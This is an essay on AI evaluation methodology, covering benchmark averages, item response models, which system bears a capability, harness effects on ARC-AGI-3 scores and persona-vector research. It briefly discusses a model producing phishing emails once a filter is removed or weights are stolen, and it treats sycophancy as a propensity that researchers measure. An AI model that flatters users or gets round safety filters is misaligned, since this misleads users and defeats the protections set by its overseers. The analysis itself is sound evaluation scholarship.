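Suppose the makers of a benchmark draw their items from some source D. A tester then runs a model on them with settings s, which include the prompt, the procedure for picking tokens and the scoring rule. Let m(q, s) be the probability that the model gets item q right under those settings. The percentage correct is an estimate of

E[m(q, s)], for q drawn from D.

A benchmark average estimates a model's expected success rate on further items from the same source, under the same settings. A larger benchmark gives a more precise estimate. A score of 62.5% has a 95% margin of error of about 9.5 percentage points with 100 items, and of less than one point with 12,500. But if the benchmark's makers took whatever items were at hand, nobody can say what the source is, so strictly the score describes only those items.

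A score can also fall for reasons unrelated to what the benchmark is meant to test. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) describes a model that engineers at the Chinese company Baidu trained further. Nearly all its benchmark scores rose, but its score on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, fell by almost half, to 25.1. The model often gave the right answer and then kept writing, because the further training had left out the signal that teaches a model when to stop. Its reasoning had not become worse. When the engineers restored the signal, without changing the training data, the score rose to 66.4, higher than before the further training.

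Averaging also assumes that errors cancel out. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, a paper arguing that every evaluation needs an explicit theory of capability, trace this assumption to classical test theory, which psychologists developed in the early twentieth century. In that theory, an observed score is a true score plus an error, and the errors average out to zero. Jo and Wilson think this is reasonable for people, who slip at random, but not for language models, which respond systematically to wording. A benchmark usually has one wording per question, and the same few people write all the questions. If their style suits a model, it may help the model on every question, and adding more questions in that style won't cancel the effect.

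### Tea at 62.5%

Voudouris and colleagues illustrate what they think is wrong with averages by imagining that we want to measure the temperature of a cup of tea but have no theory of heat. We collect eight indicators: some glass tubes of unknown liquids, each with a single mark, a piece of chocolate, your hand and mine. We dip each one in the tea and note whether the liquid passed its mark, whether the chocolate melted and whether we flinched. Five of the eight respond, so we report the tea's temperature as 62.5%.

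The number has some meaning, since hotter tea sets off more indicators. But a different set of indicators would give a different number for the same tea, and the procedure provides no way to measure anything hotter than the highest temperature they can register.

We also need to know the temperature at which each indicator responds. If the eight thresholds were 30, 34, 40, 45, 50, 60, 70 and 80 °C, the same five responses would mean that the tea is between 50 and 60 °C. In a benchmark, the equivalent of a threshold is a measure of what each problem demands.

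Even without the thresholds, the count would rank cups of tea correctly, apart from ties, as long as the indicators were reliable. A hotter cup sets off every indicator that a cooler one does, because all the indicators respond to a single property, temperature. Mathematics problems are less alike, so one model may be better at geometry and another at long calculations. Their ranking then depends on how much geometry the benchmark contains.

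For the same reason, an average doesn't show which feature of the tasks causes a model to fail. A model that scores 62.5% on MATH might be failing the long problems, the geometry problems or the ones with awkward answer formats. A developer who wants to improve the model needs to know which, and so does a customer whose problems are longer than those on the test.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Construct validity is how well a test measures the property it is said to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well developers of language-model benchmarks had addressed it. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed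 benchmark and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure. The reviewers judged 48% of those definitions to be contested, as with "harmlessness", which can be defined in many ways. So about six in ten benchmarks had a contested definition or none. The makers of 39% of the benchmarks chose at least some of the items because they were readily available. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what they said it did.

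Bean and colleagues use the AIME to show how convenient items can limit what a benchmark average predicts. The AIME is an American school mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's average on them therefore wouldn't predict how well it does with larger numbers.

These percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. A benchmark may be valid even if its paper doesn't argue that it is. Bean and colleagues examined GSM8K, a set of school word problems, in detail and concluded that it is a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions. They are less confident in using it to draw conclusions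 about logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. They suggest rating how much of each skill every problem demands, as Zhou and colleagues did with their 18 scales.

### When the average is the right number

Suppose a company wants a model to answer customer emails. It picks 1,000 of last year's emails at random and runs two models on them with the prompt it intends to use. One answers 92% correctly and the other 88%. If next year's emails are similar, the company can expect about four more correct answers per hundred from the first model. It doesn't need to know what makes an email difficult, because it only cares about the average over its own mix of emails. The average stops being the right number if the mix changes, for example because the company starts selling in another country.

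Averages are also easy to compute and repeatable. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) recalculated the scores on its 899-question benchmark 1,000 times, using a random half of the questions each time. The best model stayed in first place 94% of the time, and gaps of less than about two percentage points were too small to distinguish from chance. Since all the halves came from the same 899 questions, this shows only that the result is stable for questions of that kind.

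There is better evidence that rankings can carry over to other tests even when scores don't. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt discusses ImageNet, the set of labelled photographs that dominated image-recognition research in the 2010s. Models' accuracies change from one set of images to another, even when the sets are similar, but the models' ranking mostly stays the same. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot to be as unlike ImageNet as possible, except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that the main scientific product of benchmarks is rankings.

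But he doesn't think this stability extends to today's language-model benchmarks. Models train on different data, so one may do better just because it has practised more for a particular test. Many benchmarks also combine several tasks into one ranking, which can have odd effects. Suppose model P beats model Q on two tasks out of three, and we rank models by their average place. P comes first. Now add two weak models that do badly on the first two tasks but happen to finish between Q and P on the third. P drops from second place to fourth on that task, its average place falls to 2, and Q wins with 1.67. Nothing about P or Q has changed. (A plain average of percentages avoids this problem, but it still depends on the mix of tasks.)

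Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured how much benchmarks disagree by ranking 61 language models on 24 benchmarks. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau was 0.52, so ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs on average. The tau between the two mathematics benchmarks was only slightly higher, at 0.55.

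They then gave every model the same additional training for each benchmark before testing it. The average tau rose to 0.76, which means agreement on about 88% of pairs, and a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. Much of the disagreement had apparently come from unequal preparation. The models were fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and most of the tests were multiple choice. Because of the additional training, the ranking also measures how good each model could become, which helps a company that plans to train a model further but not one that will use it as released.

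Benchmark scores are still related closely enough for one to help predict another. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted missing scores in a table of models' benchmark results from the rest of the table. When two models' true scores on a benchmark were at least five points apart, the predictions ranked them correctly 92% of the time.

Jo and Wilson accept that rough averages are useful for fast engineering work, where simplicity matters and a developer mainly wants to know whether the latest change helped. But they worry that other people later quote the same numbers as evidence of reasoning or safety.

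### A hidden ability

If many different tests rank systems in much the same way, a common ability may explain the results. Psychologists have long reasoned this way about people. According to Stanford HAI's workshop report *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo argued that AI needs something like psychometrics, which infers "latent traits" from patterns across several tests. His co-organizer Olawale Salaudeen cautioned that AI models may have quite different traits from people.

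The simplest model of this kind is the one that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives each system an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, both on the same scale, and the probability of success is

p = exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b)).

A system has an even chance of getting an item right when the item's difficulty equals the system's ability. Here θ is a single number, whereas in the dispositional account's formula it stands for any properties of the system that matter. Testers estimate the abilities and difficulties together from a table of which systems got which items right.

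Suppose system X has an ability of 1 and system Y an ability of 0, and there are three items.

| Difficulty of item | X succeeds | Y succeeds | X's odds divided by Y's |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 88% | 73% | 2.7 |
| 0 | 73% | 50% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 27% | 12% | 2.7 |

The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. X's odds are 2.7 times Y's on every item, so this ratio doesn't depend on which items a tester picks. Average scores do depend on the items. If X takes only the two harder items and Y only the two easier ones, X averages 50% and Y 62%, which puts them in the wrong order. A tester who knows how difficult the items are can correct for this.

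Items can be compared in the same way. Take the items with difficulties 0 and 2, and consider only the occasions on which a system gets exactly one of them right. The odds that it was the easier one are

exp(θ − 0) / exp(θ − 2) = exp(2) ≈ 7.4.

The ability θ cancels out. If a system gets only one of the two items right, that item will be the easier one about 88% of the time, whether the system is X or Y. A tester can therefore estimate how much harder one item is than another using results from weak systems, strong systems or a mixture of both.

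Psychometricians call this property specific objectivity. It requires that a comparison between two students not depend on which questions they were asked, and that a comparison between two questions not depend on which students answered them (*Measuring student understanding in quantum computing*, 2026). AI researchers want something similar when they compare models from different years, which have often been tested on different benchmarks. To make such comparisons possible, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) places models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties on one numerical scale.

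When all systems answer the same items, however, the Rasch model ranks them in the same order as their percentages of correct answers. Two systems with the same number of correct answers get the same ability estimate, regardless of which items they got right. So a Rasch estimate, like an average, doesn't show why a system fails.

More complex models in this family also let items differ in how sharply they separate strong systems from weak ones. Jo and Wilson applied such a model to seven small language models on eight tasks. Its rankings mostly matched those from plain accuracy, but it separated some language models that accuracy could not. One language model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a lower estimated ability on the task with easier questions.

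### Is difficulty just another word for failure?

Voudouris and colleagues object that estimating difficulty and ability this way is circular. A high difficulty means only that many systems failed the item, and a low ability means only that a system failed items that others tended to solve. They also object that the estimates depend on which other systems were tested, even though testing one system can't change another's capability.

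The Rasch model isn't circular in the sense that no results could prove it wrong. It implies that the 88% in the example is the same for every system. If strong systems got the easier item right in 88% of the relevant cases and weak ones in only 60%, the model would be false for those items. A tester can also estimate difficulties from 50 systems and use them to predict which items a fifty-first will fail. That prediction can be wrong, because other systems' failures on an item don't guarantee that this one will fail it.

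A system's estimated ability depends on the other systems partly because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so someone has to choose a zero. Suppose a tester sets the average ability to zero, and three systems come out at −1, 0 and 1. If a much stronger system is then added, four points above the middle one, the average rises by one point. The original three now have abilities of −2, −1 and 0, but the distances between them are the same. According to *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024), the choice of reference point usually matters little in practice within a single analysis but becomes crucial when comparing difficulties estimated from different groups. Testers can keep the zero from shifting by fixing it to a particular set of items.

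The objection is much stronger when the Rasch model doesn't fit. Suppose a test has one mathematics question and one law question. Systems trained mainly on mathematics get the mathematics question right 80% of the time and the law question 40% of the time, and the percentages are reversed for systems trained mainly on law. In a table of nine mathematics systems and one law system, 76% of answers to the mathematics question are right, compared with 44% for the law question, so law looks harder. With nine law systems and one mathematics system, mathematics looks harder. A law system that took only law questions would seem very able on a scale built from the first group and much less able on a scale built from the second.

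The crossing curves of systems A and B, which had equal averages, would not fit the model either, because the ratio of their odds changes with the number of steps. A poor fit may also be hard to notice, since the systems in an AI study are often few and closely related, as Voudouris and colleagues point out.

When a model doesn't fit the results of a student test, the standard response among test builders is to revise the test and keep the model. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* follows the Rasch tradition in recommending this. In the example, that could mean dropping the law question. The remaining questions may measure mathematical ability well, but that is narrower than what the full test covered. AI researchers more often fit a model to results from existing benchmarks, which they take as they are, so they don't have the option of revising the test.

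Even a model that fits the data perfectly doesn't explain why an item is difficult. A long multiplication and a question about contract law could both have a difficulty of 2, and we couldn't tell from that number what makes either of them hard or how to write a new item of the same difficulty. Voudouris and colleagues criticize uses of the model that leave difficulty unexplained, but they concede that this limitation isn't inherent in the model. In research on human memory, for example, people have to remember a series of items while dealing with distractions. Theory predicts that this is harder when the distractors are the same items in a different order than when they are in the same order, which gives researchers a cause of difficulty that they can vary.

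### Building difficulty out of features

The linear logistic test model, which G. H. Fischer described in 1973, adds such causes to the Rasch model. Each item no longer gets a difficulty of its own. Its difficulty is a weighted sum of features that testers can measure in advance:

b = c + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Here the f's are the amounts of each feature, the w's are the weights estimated from the results, and c is a constant. Suppose that for arithmetic problems, c is −3, each step adds 0.5 and each carried digit adds 0.25. A problem with six steps and four carries has a difficulty of 1, so a system with an ability of 1 solves it half the time. A problem with eight steps and eight carries has a difficulty of 3, so the same system should solve it about 12% of the time, a prediction we can make even if nobody has tried that problem. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this model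 can generalize in ways that ordinary uses of item response theory (the family that includes the Rasch model) cannot.

The chosen features can turn out to be wrong, like any proposed task demand. The model also assumes that each feature has the same weight for every system. But on the formula's scale, an extra step reduces system A's performance four times as much as system B's, so no single weight is right for both. Fitting the formula to one system alone avoids this problem and produces the kind of response curve that the dispositional account requires, but all the data must then come from that system.

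Ability estimates can also be wrong because the theory of the tasks leaves out a skill. Jo and Wilson tried two models that explain success by separate skills, such as social reasoning. One of them also included world knowledge, which partly underlies social reasoning and affects tasks such as recommending films. From the same answers, that model gave a much higher estimate of social reasoning, because missing knowledge could account for some of the failures. A developer who relied on the other model's estimate might waste effort training the system to improve its social reasoning.

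Li and colleagues propose a less mathematical way to bring in the structure of tasks. They sort benchmark items by the information the model has to work from, the type of task, the operations needed to reach the answer, and the form the answer must take. Items that are similar in all four respects form a *capability slice*, and a capability is a model's consistent pattern of behaviour over one or more slices. Only repeated failures on similar items count as a weakness. A slice can include items from different benchmarks, and items from the same benchmark can belong to different slices. Sorting by the form of the answer led the engineers to the fault behind the fall in BBH.

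They also used slices to find out why a model was weak at the AIME, and found that it struggled with particular combinations of operations, such as keeping track of constraints while handling boundary cases. They then chose training examples that matched the weakest combinations, without increasing the amount of such training data. Of the 30 problems in the 2025 competition, the number that the model solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from two (6.7%) to eight (26.7%). For the 30 problems in 2026, it rose from zero to eight. This is a real improvement for such a weak model, but the numbers are too small to show which of the targeted combinations were responsible.

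A success rate within a slice is still an average, but over items that are more alike. It's more informative than a benchmark score because the tester knows what the items have in common without looking at which models solved them. But most of the characteristics are categories, which can't be extrapolated beyond the tested cases the way a count of steps can. A model's record on short algebra problems with numerical answers gives no rule for predicting its record on long ones. Dividing items more finely also leaves fewer in each slice. With ten values for each of the four characteristics, there would be 10,000 possible slices, many of them empty.

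In their AIME results, Li and colleagues found that the AI model did worse on several combinations of operations than the effects of the operations taken in pairs would predict. The linear logistic test model, which only adds up a weight for each operation, would probably underestimate how hard those problems are, so a tester would have to add terms for the combinations.

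## Which system has the disposition and what inside it produces the behaviour

A response curve describes one fixed system, so a tester has to specify the system. The thing that has a disposition is called its bearer. The bearer of fragility is the glass, but the name of an AI model may refer to a file of numbers, a chat product or something in between. Voudouris and colleagues complain that benchmark scores often mix these together, so it is unclear which one a score describes.

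### From the weights to the user

The narrowest system that could have the disposition is the model's weights, or parameters. The weights only turn a list of tokens into scores for the next one, so a system that writes text also needs a sampling method to pick tokens. Developers usually add a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message. They may also connect the model to tools such as web search and to a memory of earlier conversations. Commercial products often have filters that block certain requests and answers. The broadest system that could have the disposition also includes the person using the product.

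The claim that an AI writes phishing emails, which trick people into revealing their passwords, can be true or false depending on how much of the system counts as the AI. For one imaginary model, the claim changes from false to true and back to false as more of the system is included.

| System | Does a phishing email result? |
|---|---|
| Weights alone | No, only scores for possible next tokens |
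| Weights with a sampling method | Yes, on request |
| The same with a system prompt that forbids fraud | No, it refuses |
| The same with tools and memory | Yes, if its memory contains a note that the user trains staff to spot scams |
| Product with filters | No, the filter deletes the email |
| Product and user | Yes, the user asks for a polite payment reminder and adds a false link |

The weights are identical in every row. A company that says its product doesn't write phishing emails and a researcher who says the model does could both be right.

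Harding and Sharadin separate claims about a model from claims about what people can do with it. Inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that can't create any by itself. Trials of people working with an AI's help measure what the people and the AI can do together, so the results depend partly on the people.

### A rule for drawing the boundary

Harding and Sharadin count a feature of the surrounding software as part of the model if every evaluation of the model holds that feature fixed. They treat anything that testers vary, such as the prompt and the sampling method, as a background condition. They therefore identify a language model with its parameters and architecture alone. They leave out the hardware because people don't normally make claims about what GPT-4 can do on particular chips. When software chains many calls to a model together in a complex way,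 they think it is appropriate to treat the result as a new model.

This rule makes the boundary depend on who is testing. Outsiders can often reach a commercial model only through the company's interface, which always applies a hidden prompt and filters. The filters are fixed in outsiders' evaluations, so they would count as part of the model. The company's own staff can switch the filters off, and once they do, the filters are no longer fixed across *all* evaluations. The boundary then depends on tests that outsiders may never hear about. Harding and Sharadin can accept this because they regard the choice of boundary as largely a convention, to be judged by its usefulness. But two groups who follow the rule may mean different things by the same model name.

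Voudouris and colleagues say that no choice of bearer is correct for every purpose and that testers should state which one they have chosen. They compare the problem to testing a glass in a protective box, where someone might mean to measure the glass but instead measure the glass and box together. They recommend that every evaluation examine the system that users face, and that safety evaluations examine the base model more thoroughly, because a hard enough shake can still break a glass in a box.

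Measuring the model and its filter separately can reveal what testing the finished product alone would miss. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of harmful requests and a filter catches 95% of those answers. Then 1% of the requests succeed. A tester who sends the finished product 100 such requests has a 37% chance of seeing no harmful answer, assuming the requests succeed or fail independently. A tester who knows both figures can predict the 1% rate and that it will rise to 20% if somebody removes the filter.

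The two papers largely agree that when a filter never fails, the model can still produce the harmful answer, but the model and filter together can't. Harding and Sharadin say that the filter masks the model's ability, as packing masks the fragility of a glass. But if we ask whether the whole product has the ability, the filter counts as part of the product. Sungho Choi held that a glass isn't fragile if its inner structure would make it unbreakable at the first touch. By the same reasoning, the product lacks the ability. Randolph Clarke and several other philosophers reject Choi's view, so they could say that the product has the ability but one of its parts keeps it from showing.

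### Can a thing's surroundings give it a disposition?

If David Lewis is right that things with the same internal make-up have the same dispositions, then a copy of a model's weights behind a company's filter has the same dispositions as a copy on a thief's computer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that not all dispositions are intrinsic, because some depend partly on a thing's surroundings. It describes a counterexample from Sydney Shoemaker, whose key was disposed to open his front door. If someone replaces the lock, the key loses that disposition, though the key itself hasn't changed. One reply is that the key only ever had the disposition to open locks of a certain type, which it keeps. Jennifer McKitrick argues that this reply fails and that many dispositions are extrinsic, including weight, visibility and vulnerability. An astronaut weighs less on the Moon than on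 Earth, and a small country may become vulnerable when an ally withdraws its troops, though nothing inside the country has changed.

If all dispositions are intrinsic, adding a filter can't change what the weights are disposed to do, and a company that relies on the filter for safety can only make safety claims about its product, not about the model itself. If some dispositions are extrinsic, the filter may change the model's own dispositions. Being dangerous to the public seems to be extrinsic, like being vulnerable, so a model could stop being dangerous when the company adds a filter and become dangerous again when a thief copies the weights without it.

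Both sides can agree about what would happen after the theft and still disagree about whether the theft gives the model a disposition or exposes one it already had. But someone who accepts extrinsic dispositions has to describe the model's surroundings as well as the model, since "this model is safe" could be true in one place and false in another.

Voudouris and colleagues define a disposition as an intrinsic feature of a system. They cite several works for this definition, including McKitrick's paper *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions*, but don't discuss that paper's argument. Their method of measurement doesn't depend on whether dispositions are intrinsic. A tester can count a filter meant to block harmful answers as part of the system that has the disposition, or treat the filter's presence as a feature of the context and vary it. The same experiments show how often harmful answers get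 through in both cases.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A dispute over test results in September 2026 depended on which system was treated as having the disposition. The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score takes into account how many actions a model needs compared with people. The model plays through a harness, software that shows it the state of the game and passes on its moves.

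*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, reports results for two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it selects. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and shorten long conversations by summarizing them (compaction). Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

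| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The two best scores come from different settings, but the gap is large at every setting, including 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. The Standard harness also cost more than the Provider Adapter at every setting, so its lower scores weren't due to a smaller budget.

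The effect of reasoning effort depended on the harness. On the Standard harness, going from no reasoning to maximum effort raised the score by 27.5 points. On the Provider Adapter, it raised the score by two points, perhaps because the scores were already near the top of the scale. A tester who used only the Provider Adapter might conclude that reasoning effort makes almost no difference to Astra on these games.

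The 62.7% describes Astra when it has to decide for itself what to write down, and the 99.9% describes Astra with OpenAI's system for managing its context. Neither figure describes the weights alone, which can't play a game. According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models using the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it.

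OpenAI had already argued that the Standard harness made its models look worse than they were. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports an experiment with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the benchmark's public games. ARC Prize's harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

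On this argument, the Standard harness is like the badly lit room in which Kevin misjudges vases. Harding and Sharadin say that a fair comparison gives each model its best conditions. That would favour the 99.9% score, provided that the harness that produced it doesn't solve any of the puzzle itself. Nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that it does, since it preserves what the model has already worked out and supplies no information about the games. But the preserved reasoning is hidden from ARC Prize, so outsiders can't check exactly what the model carries from one move to the next.

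ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness for ease of comparison, but also because it provides all the information needed to solve each game. ARC Prize believes that a future AI with general, human-level intelligence should be able to succeed with it. If keeping useful notes is part of the capability being measured, software that removes the need for notes makes the test easier, and 62.7% is the better figure. The 99.9% figure is the better guide for someone who will use Astra in ChatGPT or in OpenAI's coding product Codex, since OpenAI says it uses both features there.

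ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, where the model could write and run its own code. For one maze-like game, Astra wrote a program to find routes and another to predict how the guards would move. ARC Prize says these results show the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human players had no code interpreter. The 99.9% result also combines the performance of the model and OpenAI's context management.

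The two scores soon caused confusion. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's score as 99.9%. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including its own, compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain. About 37 points of the reported difference came from changing the harness and the effort setting.

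### Does the disposition belong to the model at all?

Changing the harness can alter performance so much that some people would stop attributing the disposition to the model. *Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) defines intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully and argues that it belongs to an agent together with its context, which may include tools, language and other agents.

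Barack and Jaegle's main illustration is a battery, a copper wire and a bulb socket, which together are disposed to light a bulb that someone screws in. The battery alone isn't, because no current reaches the bulb without the wire and socket. They find the same for every other incomplete combination of parts and conclude that only the whole system has the disposition. They then reason that the disposition to succeed at a task belongs to the agent and context together, because the agent's success drops sharply outside a suitable context.

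The argument seems to prove too much. Sugar doesn't dissolve outside a liquid, but nobody concludes that solubility belongs to the sugar and the water together, because the water is part of the stimulus condition. The battery could likewise be described as disposed to light a bulb when connected to one by a wire and socket. So the drop in performance doesn't by itself show whether the context is part of the bearer or part of the conditions.

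Comparisons also become difficult if the context always belongs to the bearer. Barack and Jaegle accept this and conclude that intelligence can't be compared across agents. But to draw a response curve, a tester has to hold the bearer fixed and vary the context. If every change of context creates a new bearer, each bearer's curve has only one point. It is more useful to include in the bearer whatever will stay the same in use. Compaction belongs in the bearer for a customer who always runs Astra with it, but a researcher who wants to know what compaction contributes has to leave it out of the bearer and vary it.

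### Three claims about causes

Whichever system has the disposition, something in it has to help produce the behaviour. Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson called this the causal basis of the disposition in *Three Theses about Dispositions* (1982). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they defined it as the property that, together with the stimulus, is sufficient to cause the manifestation. If the disposition is probabilistic, the basis and the stimulus need only be sufficient to give the manifestation the relevant probability, so the definition also covers a language model that picks its tokens at random.

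"Three Theses about Dispositions" (Prior, Pargetter and Jackson, 1982) argues that every disposition has a causal basis, which is a property of the object that helps cause the behaviour. Suppose someone knocks an object in a world where earlier events determine everything that happens. If it is determined that the object won't break, it isn't fragile. If it is determined that it will, the knock and some property of the object must together be sufficient to cause the breaking, and that property is the causal basis of its fragility. Some philosophers think that fundamental particles are an exception, because an electron, for example, has an electric charge but apparently no parts that could explain it. A language model has billions of parameters, so there is no similar reason to doubt that its dispositions have a causal basis.

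They also claimed that a disposition is distinct from its basis. Some fragile things break because their atoms are irregularly arranged, and others because the bonds between their molecules are weak. Fragility can't be identical to both properties, because they are different properties. David Armstrong held instead that fragility is identical to whatever property plays the right causal role. Stephen Mumford takes the middle position that each *instance* of fragility is identical to an instance of some basis. The argument from varied bases also applies to AI. One model may add two-digit numbers by a rule and another by looking up stored sums, so the capability to give the right sum can't be identical to either mechanism.

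"Three Theses about Dispositions" (Prior, Pargetter and Jackson, 1982) argues that dispositions cause nothing. If a glass's molecular structure and a blow are enough to cause the glass to break, no other property of the glass helps cause the breaking. Fragility is distinct from the molecular structure, so it isn't a cause. This argument assumes that an event can't have two sufficient causes at once. Jonathan Schaffer replies that events routinely do. When a large rock breaks a window, each half of the rock would have been enough to break it.

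Voudouris and colleagues cite the same paper for their own three commitments (causal basis, degrees and comparability), but only the causal basis is on both lists. The difference matters because they also say that a capability "explains patterns of performance", which is hard to accept if an explanation must include a cause and dispositions cause nothing.

On one reading of their formula p(v | π, θ), the features of the context, π, and the properties of the system, θ, jointly cause the behaviour, and the disposition is the whole relationship between context and behaviour. They can then accept that dispositions don't cause behaviour. But they also suggest that θ could be a list of very specific capabilities, one for each demand. That would make capabilities causes again, as navigation and vision are in the model of the Animal-AI results.

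### "Because it is capable"

In a play by Molière, a character explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to put people to sleep. The joke is that this explains nothing. Saying that a model solved a problem because it is capable of solving such problems looks just as empty. If being capable means that the model would solve such problems, the explanation repeats what it was supposed to explain.

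Attributing a model's success to a capability implies that the model didn't succeed by luck and would probably solve similar problems. Ryle's parrot produces a valid conclusion without being logical, so calling someone logical says more than that they once produced a valid conclusion. McKitrick also argues that the most plausible accounts of causal relevance give no clear reason to exclude dispositions.

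A response curve explains more than the word "capable" does. System A, for example, solves nearly all three-step problems and almost no nine-step ones. If testers varied the number of steps while holding everything else constant, they can say that system A failed a particular problem because it had nine steps, and that it would probably have solved a three-step version. This explanation can be tested, and it identifies something a user could change. Explaining why extra steps cause system A to fail would still require studying the causal basis.

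### Measuring from outside and looking inside

Voudouris and colleagues say that measuring a disposition is logically independent of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. A tester can find the force at which a glass breaks without understanding its molecular structure, and the number of steps at which a model starts to fail without knowing what goes wrong inside it. The tester still needs evidence that the properties of the system and the task together cause the result, and controlled variation can supply that evidence.

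Harding and Sharadin, by contrast, think that testers sometimes have to look inside a model, for instance when a capability is partly defined by how the model does the task. A tester might then require the model to represent a certain property of its input as well as give the right answer.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. On a purely behavioural account, two systems that would behave identically in every possible context have the same disposition. But testers only observe some contexts. The model that adds by a rule and the one with stored sums will probably differ on three-digit problems, and a tester who couldn't run those problems would have a good reason to look inside. Internal evidence can therefore help to predict behaviour in untested contexts, even though it isn't needed to define the disposition.

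Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) linked internal activity to propensities such as sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The researchers gave small language models system prompts that either encouraged or discouraged the trait. They recorded the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, and subtracted the average for answers without the trait from the average for answers with it. The difference, which they call a persona vector, is a direction in the space of possible activations.

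When the researchers added this vector to a model's activations, its answers became more sycophantic. This is evidence that the direction helps cause the behaviour rather than merely accompanying it. Balasubramanian and colleagues used a similar intervention to improve a model's mathematics. The position of the activations along the vector just before an answer also helped to predict how strongly the answer would show the trait. But the predictions worked mostly by distinguishing prompts that encouraged the trait from prompts that discouraged it, and they were weaker among prompts of the same kind.

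Activations depend on the prompt as well as the weights, so one high reading may show only that the prompt invited flattery. To find a lasting tendency, a tester has to compare readings across many prompts. The researchers came closer to finding one when they trained models further and found that changes in a trait correlated with shifts in average activations along its vector. But they relied on another language model's ratings to decide which answers showed the trait. If that model rated ordinary politeness as sycophancy, the vector would partly measure politeness.

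## Why the same model behaves differently in different contexts

A language model uses its weights to compute the probabilities for the next token from all the text so far, including the system prompt, the earlier conversation, the user's latest message and whatever it has already written in reply. A change anywhere in that text can change the model's activations, and therefore the probabilities and what it writes, even though the weights stay the same.

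### How training ties behaviour to cues

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. Chemists, novelists and teenagers wrote that text, and they would continue the same sentence differently. Cues about who is writing and why therefore help the model predict the next token.

An idealized predictor would work out how likely each type of author is and combine their predictions:

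P(next | input) = Σₖ P(author type k | input) × P(next | author type k, input).

Suppose every author is either careful, and finishes a sum correctly 99% of the time, or careless, and does so 60% of the time. If a neatly written prompt makes a careful author 90% likely, the predictor gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.6, or about 95%. If spelling mistakes in the prompt reduce that 90% to 50%, this probability falls to about 80%, even though the predictor's arithmetic ability is the same in both cases.

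Real models don't contain a list of author types, but the example shows why a good predictor of mixed text would respond to features unrelated to the sum. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) concludes from earlier experiments that a prompt both specifies the task and influences how the model represents it.

After pre-training, developers train the model further so that it answers as a helpful assistant by default. This makes assistant-like text probable across a wide range of inputs, but the model still computes every probability from the whole input. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that almost all chat models were less sensitive to the prompt than their base models, and that larger models in a series were less sensitive than smaller ones. According to the review *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), later models may no longer need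 carefully chosen worked examples, but their behaviour can still change with the phrasing, the order of turns, the requested output format and the available tools.

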